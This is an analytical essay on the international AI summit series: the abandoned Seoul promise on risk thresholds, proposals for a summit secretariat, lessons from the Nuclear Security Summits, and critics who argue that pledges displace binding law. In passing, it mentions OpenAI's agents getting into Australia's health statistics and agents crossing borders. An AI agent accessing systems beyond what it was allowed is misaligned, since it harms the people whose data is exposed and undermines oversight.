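The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals for thresholds of severe risk ready for the Paris summit, less than nine months later. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) listed factors a threshold might take into account, such as a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards resist attack and the larger system it might become part of. But it named no country to lead the work, no working group and no date for a first meeting.

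Officials presented the promise as firmer than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described it as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had only planned to collaborate on identifying them. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, distinguished the governments' thresholds from the companies', saying that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

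Six weeks later Donelan lost her seat in the general election. Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean minister who had co-chaired the meeting, left office in August. By the time of the Paris summit, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden. The promise still stood, but the politicians most likely to feel responsible for it were no longer in office.

Discussion of thresholds continued at first. The OECD asked for public comments on thresholds for advanced AI that summer. In November, Britain's institute and the research organisation GovAI held a conference ahead of the Paris summit, but it was about the companies' safety frameworks. A month before Paris, Dennis and colleagues called for progress reports on three initiatives from the earlier summits: the companies' commitments, the scientific report and the institutes' network. They did not include the governments' own thresholds, although they supported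 the summit series and wanted its promises kept.

A draft of the Paris statement leaked the week before the summit, and Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out that it contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. The safety passage was still unchanged in the final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Of the 27 countries that had made the promise in Seoul, 21 signed this statement, including France and India. A year later, India hosted a summit in New Delhi whose declaration does not mention thresholds either. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

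Governments may have had good reasons to stop. Researchers did not agree on how to measure the relevant capabilities, and the new American administration would probably have rejected any shared limit. Officials may also have exchanged proposals that they never published. But no government publicly explained why it had abandoned the work, as far as the summit texts show, and nobody was responsible for asking for an explanation.

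On the host's side, at least, this probably happened more by choice than through forgetting. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that Emmanuel Macron wanted a summit about opportunity, and Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran it, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A secretariat could not have changed their minds, but it could have circulated a page recording that the proposals were due and that none had arrived. The French organisers would then have had to drop the promise openly, and the other 20 signatories would have had a chance to object.

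Another promise in the Seoul statement fared much better. Ministers planned to share "best practices and evaluation datasets" through their safety institutes and work together on guidelines for testing. This promise was no more binding than the one on thresholds and hardly more precise, but the institutes had staff who could continue the work after the summit. Two promises are too few to prove a rule, and sharing test methods is politically easier than agreeing on a limit. Still, the comparison suggests that it helps to give a promise to an existing organisation.

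### What the Oxford proposals would change

In a 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. In one, a core group of governments would deal with frontier AI together with the leading companies, which might take part as observers. The other would be more open and cover uses of AI in the public interest, and the host could choose its subjects. France and India could then have held the summits they wanted without taking frontier risk off the agenda.

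They also proposed a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next and work with the host's staff. Three successive hosts would plan together, and officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco had already suggested working groups that carry over between summits, which would have suited the promise about thresholds well.

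Most of this has not happened. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They renewed their main recommendations.

| Proposal | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep a separate track for frontier AI | Not adopted |
| Retain a core team across summits | Not adopted |
| Have past, present and future hosts plan together | Informal cooperation between hosts |
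| Choose hosts two years ahead | Done for 2028, but not for Geneva |
| Meet every year | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva |
| Hold technical and ministerial meetings in between | Preparatory events, but no regular ministerial meeting |

Even the choice of hosts has been confusing. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the host for 2028, had also announced it would co-host in 2027, but nobody had confirmed this. In May, Swiss officials told a workshop that the UAE and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits.

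The growing gaps between summits are a bigger problem. They have lasted about six, nine, twelve and now sixteen months. If the UN panel is right that the software tasks AI agents can manage double in length every four to seven months, those tasks will be between five and sixteen times as long in Geneva as they were in New Delhi. A promise made at one summit may have to cover a different technology by the next, which makes the lack of meetings in between more harmful.

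The proposals also have weaknesses. Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members for the frontier track (15 countries and the EU), and only members could host. Switzerland is not on the list, so it could not have hosted the Geneva summit under their rules. Limiting membership to countries with advanced AI would also exclude most of the countries that the technology will affect. The memo acknowledges this problem and offers these countries the second track, which may look like a consolation prize.

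It also concedes that no design can replace political will. Hosts put prestige and money into a summit partly because they can shape it, and leaders come partly because another leader has invited them. A strong secretariat could preserve more knowledge from one summit to the next, but it could also weaken both of these incentives, so that the summits produce less knowledge to preserve.

### Geneva's plans

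The Swiss organisers seem to understand the problem. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop in May at which Swiss officials said they wanted to give the series more continuity and were considering how to institutionalise it without duplicating the UN's work. The ICT4Peace Foundation and the organisers of the GenAI Zürich conference also held a consultation to inform Switzerland's plans. The foundation's report on it, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), found frustration with summit principles that nobody puts into practice.

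Switzerland's environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the preparations, with help from the foreign and economic ministries. Fabiola Gianotti coordinates them. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out giving them any influence over the agenda or the political outcomes. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part in a series of events called Road to Geneva.

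Swiss ministers also have national aims, as every host has had. Albert Rösti, who heads the lead department, told a business forum in September that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti recalled the earlier summits in Britain, France and India. Either he or the reporter may have left out South Korea, where ministers made the promise on thresholds.

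Switzerland and the UAE, the next two hosts, both signed the Seoul promise. They could therefore revive it without asking anyone to accept a new principle. They would only need to put it back on the agenda and assign a named group to report on it.

A group outside government may remind governments what was promised at earlier summits. After New Delhi, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, announced that it would track progress on past and future summit commitments. Its *Building Momentum* gives no date for publishing the results. The organisation also plans regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. It knows the field well, but it will be assessing promises made by some of its own members, so publishing the evidence behind each verdict would help.

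Participants in the May workshop wanted a more formal system, with a public register that gives each commitment an owner and a deadline, a review halfway between summits, and independent monitoring. They discussed the UN's reviews of countries' human-rights records as one model, in particular a traffic-light system for tracking what each country has done. The register would cost little, and it would achieve the part of the Oxford proposals' purpose that Switzerland can achieve without anyone else's agreement.

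### The Nuclear Security Summits

Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Like the AI summits, these meetings produced communiqués with no legal force. One difference was that organizers asked each country to bring its own promise, which diplomats called a "house gift". A government could offer to give up its highly enriched uranium, convert a research reactor to safer fuel or ratify a treaty. It did not need the 50 or so other participants to agree.

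Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. It sent the last of about 234 kilograms to Russia in March 2012, a few days before the Seoul summit. In return, the United States paid for the removal and for a new research facility in Kharkiv. At the final summit, Obama said that since the effort began, governments had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for about 150 bombs.

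The summits weren't responsible for all of this. The United States had been helping other countries give up such material since the 1990s, and had already removed about 600 kilograms from Kazakhstan in 1994. Governments also chose their own promises, so many probably promised things they were already planning to do. And the meetings barely addressed military stocks, which contain most of the world's weapons-usable material. But several countries, including Ukraine, finished removals just before a summit, which suggests that the deadlines at least sped up the work.

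Sherpas met repeatedly between these summits, many countries reported on their earlier promises, and outside researchers checked the reports. This helped governments retain knowledge from one summit to the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, already advised governments on protecting nuclear material and was ready to continue the work.

In 2016 the leaders prepared for the end of their meetings by adopting action plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two international partnerships. About 40 countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which senior officials still discuss the old commitments. Five weeks after the last summit, a stronger version of the treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force. Governments had adopted it in 2005, and leaders at the summits had pressed them to ratify it.

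These bodies preserved knowledge better than they sustained progress. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that has rated countries' nuclear security since 2012, found in 2020 that progress had slowed considerably. In 2023 it found that security was getting worse for the first time since the ratings began. The end of the summits is only one possible cause. Countries had done the easiest removals of nuclear material first, and cooperation between the United States and Russia had collapsed after Russia seized Crimea, with Russia not attending the last summit.

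The uranium removed from Ukraine has not gone back, even though leaders stopped holding nuclear summits and Russia later invaded. The most important difference with AI is that almost every promise is to keep doing something. Companies must keep testing each new model and governments must keep paying their testers, so the gains can disappear as soon as attention fades. AI summits therefore need a permanent institutional memory more than the nuclear summits did, but they have no equivalent of the IAEA to provide it.

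The house gifts would be easier to copy. Each government could bring one promise to Geneva, such as to state publicly, by a set date, which test results would lead it to ask a company to hold back a model. Countries willing to act would not have to wait for the most reluctant signatory, and the register could list specific promises.

### When a permanent body loses its purpose

One objection to creating a secretariat for AI summits is that organisations are hard to close. The UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories on their way to self-government, has had none to supervise since Palau became independent in 1994, but it still formally exists and elects a president. This costs very little, and an idle summit secretariat would not be a serious problem either. A secretariat that kept busy without a useful purpose would be worse, because its staff would have an interest in organising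 more meetings for officials who already have too many.

Governments can also redirect a body that they can't or won't close. The American institute changed its name and priorities within five months of Trump's return to office. An elected government is entitled to do that, and full independence would make an institute harder to correct if its own judgement were poor. Redirection is a greater danger with an international secretariat, because a country that hosts or pays for it may gain influence over everybody's agenda. Housing it at the OECD, for example, would put it in an organisation that China does not belong to.

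Timing makes the objection stronger. If governments had created a secretariat in 2023, its staff would have had a mandate on frontier risk to defend. If they create one in Geneva based on the latest declaration, it will inherit the New Delhi agenda, which leaves frontier risk out. Keeping track of the wrong promises would make the original ones harder to recover. Velasco and colleagues address this by proposing a separate track for frontier AI, but the secretariat would then have to wait until governments had agreed on that track.

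Spreading the knowledge among several bodies gives some protection. When the United States lost interest in the network of institutes, Britain could coordinate it, and when the United States withdrew its support from the scientific report, the writers carried on. A secretariat can also have a narrow job and an expiry date. It could keep the register of promises, ask each government for an update before every summit and publish the answers, but have no say over the agenda. Governments would have to renew it every three years, the same length as the remit of the UN's scientific panel.

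## How summits can displace stronger action

Some critics think summit promises do harm because a weak promise can take the place of a law or treaty that governments would otherwise have adopted. Keeping better track of the promises would not satisfy these critics.

### Pledges may weaken the demand for law

A company that restrains itself a little may persuade others to stop asking for more. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. They studied how each group responded to voluntary programmes, in which companies limit their environmental damage without a law requiring it.

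Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The result for officials is the most worrying because they are supposed to know the difference between a voluntary promise and a binding rule.

These experiments recorded what people wanted after learning about a programme. In real politics, campaigners would also point out the programme's flaws, and an accident might discredit it. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) sets out the rival hypothesis that people who see companies acting on a problem may conclude that it needs a law.

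In California, politicians used the AI companies' pledges as an argument for legislation, as Scott Wiener did when OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

Britain's record is less clear. Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the voluntary agreements were working well and that he would make them law within a year. Ministers then put the bill off. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration. That is a different reason from trusting the voluntary agreements, but a law is still easier to postpone when companies seem to be behaving well.

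The White House accord of September 2026 may be the best test. It covers most of the leading American developers, close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect, and Trump announced it while senators were discussing a bill to block unsafe models. If support for that bill fades and senators cite the accord, the critics will have the evidence they need, although the accord did not come from a summit.

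A pledge can do more good than harm even if it makes a law less likely. Suppose a law would remove 80 per cent of some risk and has an even chance of passing, so that it removes 40 per cent on average. A pledge would remove 20 per cent, but only if the law fails. If the pledge lowers the law's chances to 40 per cent, the average reduction rises to 44 per cent. If it lowers them to 30 per cent, the average falls to 38 per cent. In this example, the pledge is worth having as long as the law's chances stay above one in three.

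An almost empty pledge is much more dangerous. If it removes only 5 per cent of the risk, it does harm on average once the law's chances drop below about 47 per cent. But if the law had less than one chance in 16 to begin with, even this pledge could not make matters worse. The figures are invented, but they show why critics must establish what the alternative was before saying that a weak promise did damage.

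### Signing may give a government cover

Governments can also use a signature to deflect criticism. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, looked for this in the records of 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of six main UN human-rights treaties each state had ratified and compared that with how much it murdered, tortured, abducted or imprisoned people for political reasons, scored on a five-point scale mostly from the US State Department's annual reports.

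Governments that had ratified more treaties were somewhat more repressive, even after the researchers controlled for wealth, trade, democracy, population and past repression. When each treaty was considered separately, the pattern was statistically significant for five of the six, but not for the one on racial discrimination. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and the researchers say its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

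Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui explain this as a "paradox of empty promises". Ratifying a treaty carries little risk for a government, because the UN committees that monitor it cannot punish anyone. But ratifying also gives the government some legitimacy, which makes it harder for others to keep up pressure on it.

Their evidence for actual harm is weak. When they allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year, the link between treaties and repression was no longer statistically significant. They also say they cannot tell whether ratification encouraged repression or the treaties failed to stop governments that were becoming more repressive anyway.

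The measurements may also reflect stricter judgements of the same conduct. In a sample of 15 states, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that the State Department did not write noticeably more about torture after a state ratified the treaty against it, but this does not rule out stricter judgements. The political scientist Christopher Fariss later argued that monitors had become stricter over the years, and that once researchers correct for this, states that ratify treaties tend to behave better. *Justice Lost*, a later paper by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, cites Beth Simmons's finding that treaties mattered most in countries with some experience of democracy.

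Their finding about civil society is more robust. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations treated people better, and this result held after allowing for year-by-year changes. In the main model, one more treaty was associated with about as much deterioration as 230 fewer of these organisations, where the average was 495. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think campaigners used the standards in the treaties to shame governments, including those that had never ratified them. They see Thomas's account of the Helsinki Final Act as a similar argument.

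All six treaties were binding, so making an AI declaration binding would not stop governments from using it to hide inaction unless someone also enforced it.

A summit declaration probably gives a government less cover than a treaty does, because few people would assume that a country handles AI safely just because it signed in New Delhi. Companies have more to gain. Because Google had signed the Seoul commitments, it could tell its critics in the British parliament that it was fulfilling those commitments. But without them, the critics would have had no promise to hold Google to. The same text helped both sides, as one would expect from the human-rights study.

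Groups such as METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project do for AI roughly what Amnesty International does for human rights. They need specific wording to quote, so a vague declaration is worse than a precise one that governments are likely to break.

### Hosts want a showcase

The country that hosts a summit pays for it, and its leaders answer to their own voters. Those voters can see the benefits of a new data centre, while the benefit of a slightly lower risk of disaster is spread thinly across everyone in the world. A host therefore has good reason to focus the leaders' attention on investment rather than risk reduction.

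At the Paris summit, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen followed with €200 billion for Europe, most of it also private. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room. Company safety frameworks were due at this summit, but presentations on them took place in hotels around the city.

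Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted future summits to give more time to security risks. Anthropic competes to build frontier AI systems, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has no such stake, came to a similar view.

The host shared responsibility with the United States, which had insisted that the Paris statement leave out existential risk, the environment and the UN, according to a report in *The Times* cited by RUSI. The final statement discussed AI's energy use but left out existential risk. The United States still refused to sign, so if the report was right, the concession failed to win its support.

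India's summit admitted 300,000 people, about 2,000 times as many as attended Bletchley. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, promised $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035. The technology minister put total infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion. Chatham House called the event "a monument to India's AI ambitions", where visitors could see models trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud. It also explained this emphasis sympathetically, noting that automation threatens the outsourcing industry that employs many Indians.

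Large investment pledges do not by themselves show that a summit displaced anything. They are as unenforceable as safety pledges, and companies would have announced most of them elsewhere. The showcase also attracts people who would skip a technical meeting. The summit brought the safety researchers in those hotels to Paris, along with the companies they wanted to question.

The ministers' abandoned promise on risk thresholds is better evidence of displacement because it is one of the few cases where critics can say what was lost.

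### Time passes while models improve

Critics think the summits let governments feel busy while AI capabilities grew. The length of the software tasks AI agents can manage increased about 40-fold in the three years between the Bletchley summit and December 2026, if it grew at the slower of the two rates the UN's scientific panel reported.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, publishes an expert assessment of the field every five years. The third came out on 10 November 2026. The next day, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that, according to the study, talks on AI safety had brought no progress (Filippovsky, 2026, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, "Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress"). The article relied on an account in the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri*. According to that account,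 the panel found that the declarations had neither legal force nor normative effect, criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and noted that discussion had moved from safety to economic gains.

The study's main conclusions are milder. Smith (2026) lists all 12 in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The conclusion on governance is that it is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security", with little agreement among states about where it should go. None of the 12 is that the talks have made no progress. *Kommersant*'s headline is also misleading about dates, since five years is the gap between AI100 reports and the first summit was only three years ago.

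"No normative effect" fairly describes the New Delhi declaration on frontier risk, but it is too harsh for the Seoul summit. Companies made a pledge there that led several of them to publish safety frameworks, and legislators later made such frameworks compulsory.

The summits delayed action only if officials would otherwise have acted faster. The EU finished its AI Act during the first year of the series, so the meetings did not stop those who wanted to legislate. But a scheduled summit does let ministers postpone a difficult decision until then. In Seoul they put off the question of thresholds until the Paris summit, so the date that defenders describe as a deadline also allowed them to wait.

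In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. With less than four weeks left, governments do not appear to be close to an agreement.

Others want a treaty that would stop the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft in 2025 that would limit the computing power developers can use to train a model and put large clusters of AI chips under monitoring. These terms are specific enough to address the complaint that summit texts are too vague to break. A limit on computing power is also easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, though computing power becomes a less reliable measure of danger as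 developers learn to train more capable models on the same chips.

### Critics who think frontier risk is the wrong subject

Other critics objected to the Bletchley agenda itself. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 British and international organisations and experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They too called the summit a missed opportunity, but for almost the opposite reason to Amodei's. In their view, a closed meeting about remote dangers suited the companies that build frontier models and excluded the workers and communities AI was already harming through biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs.

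If they are right, Paris and New Delhi did nothing wrong by dropping frontier risk.

Officials have limited time, and at Bletchley they spent most of it on frontier risk. It is less clear that concern about frontier risk reduces concern about immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation. Immediate harms remained their greater concern throughout. The experiments measured public opinion, not how ministers spend their time, but they are the most direct evidence on the question.

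Lawmakers have also dealt with both frontier risk and present harms. The EU's AI Act regulates hiring software as well as systemic risks from the largest models, and California passed rules for companion chatbots in the same session as SB 53. When France removed frontier risk from the summit agenda, investment took its place, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of present harms "notably muted" in Paris too.

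The critics were right about who took part in the summits. Two of the AI100 conclusions Smith lists support them: a few American and Chinese organisations dominate frontier development, and the public has had little say in it. Poorer countries had even less say.

The word "remote" no longer describes frontier risks well. According to the AI100 panel, risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, while existing ethical concerns need more attention than before. After OpenAI's agents got into Australia's health statistics, frontier risk and privacy became partly the same problem.

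### Small meetings, national plans and talks among a few states

Chatham House prefers smaller gatherings to big summits. One of its examples is the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Chinese researchers attend and where no government's prestige is at stake. Chatham House hopes that scientists can keep politics out of the evidence, and suggests that Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland could build agreement on it.

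Checkel's study of committees in Strasbourg supports holding small expert meetings, since people changed their minds in the small, quiet committee. But experts cannot commit a government to anything. Chatham House also warns that small meetings can reproduce the power imbalances of large ones, because someone has to choose who attends.

After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that pushing India to combine extreme risk with inclusion and growth would be a mistake, because the outputs would be too diluted to help anyone. He proposed that Britain and the United States instead develop security testing together and bring in allies later. He expected the US government to accept this more readily because it would affect only the most advanced models. He was partly right. The American institute has since extended its testing agreements to more companies, but the Trump administration has not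 accepted international limits on them.

In *What AI Summits Are For*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht urges governments to stop looking for global rules and work on their own plans. He argues that America and China will govern the technology themselves and resist attempts by others to control it. In his view, countries without frontier developers risk suffering the dangers of AI while missing most of the benefits, so they should use summits to trade information and arrange deals, such as access to the best models in return for something the developers need.

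This is good advice for a country like Norway or Kenya, which can follow it without a rival's consent. But a national plan can only limit the damage from a model that another country's company has lost control of. Leicht also goes too far in writing that the rest of the world will not affect how the great powers govern AI, because American developers who sell in Europe already have to follow the EU's rules.

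Binding talks among a few states would address the source of the risk most directly, since an agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a Cold War precedent. After five years of inconclusive talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled its text in Moscow in under two weeks. They banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

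An AI treaty on the same pattern would start with what each side can already detect. Nobody has yet shown that one government can tell from outside what another's data centres are training, so the treaty would be limited at first, perhaps to little more than a duty to report agents that cross a border and a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

| Alternative | Who has to agree | What it could deliver | Main gap |
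|---|---|---|---|
| Small expert meetings | The experts and a willing host | Shared tests, definitions and draft thresholds | No power to commit governments |
| National strategies | One government | Better defences and access to models | Little control over foreign developers |
| Binding talks among a few states | At least Washington and Beijing | Limits on the developers that matter most | Neither government wants limits yet |

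The alternative that would achieve the most is also the hardest to get. In AFP's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026), officials and analysts describe a future shaped by one superpower's AI or the other's. Xi left Washington with an agreement on an incident channel, but three days later, in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), Bremmer still thought the two countries were heading towards confrontation. A small club could also deepen that division. Tanner and colleagues report that China wants to build alternative AI institutions, and a Western testing group would give it another reason to do so.

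### Whether a treaty was ever available

Critics who call the summits a failure for lack of a treaty need a summit at which governments could have agreed on one.

The right participants attended Bletchley, but a week beforehand Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and governments were only starting to build the means to test a model. Joe Biden would have needed the support of two-thirds of the US Senate to ratify a treaty. In Seoul, China did not even sign a plan to discuss thresholds. In Paris, the United States refused to sign a non-binding statement. By the time of the New Delhi summit, Leicht thought international governance was far from politically possible, and Chatham House called a global treaty "a distant dream".

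Governments agreed on a binding AI treaty in those years, however. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. China did not take part. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets governments exempt national security, and each can choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The convention shows that a treaty was possible as long as it did not restrict frontier developers much, but the human-rights study gives little reason to expect such a treaty to achieve much.

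A demanding treaty among willing countries was more realistic. The states that signed the Norway–Finland call could have drafted one without the United States or China, much as supporters of the land mines ban went ahead without the largest military powers. The treaty would have bound mainly countries that buy frontier AI, but those countries can refuse to admit a model that has not been independently tested. No host proposed such a treaty at a summit, so nobody knows how many governments would have joined.

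The summit declarations probably did not displace a treaty binding the United States and China, because the chance of one at any of the four summits was too small. The attack on Hugging Face changed what leaders were willing to demand within about two months, but Washington and Moscow still rejected shared controls. Governments that would not accept limits after an attack would hardly have accepted them in 2023, when the danger was still a forecast. Still, treaties may look impossible partly because nobody asks for them, and governments may have learned not to ask from a series of polite declarations.

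The summits look worse when compared with smaller steps that governments could have taken. The ministers in Seoul could have named two countries to write the proposals on thresholds and set a date for the first draft, without needing any parliament to ratify the decision.
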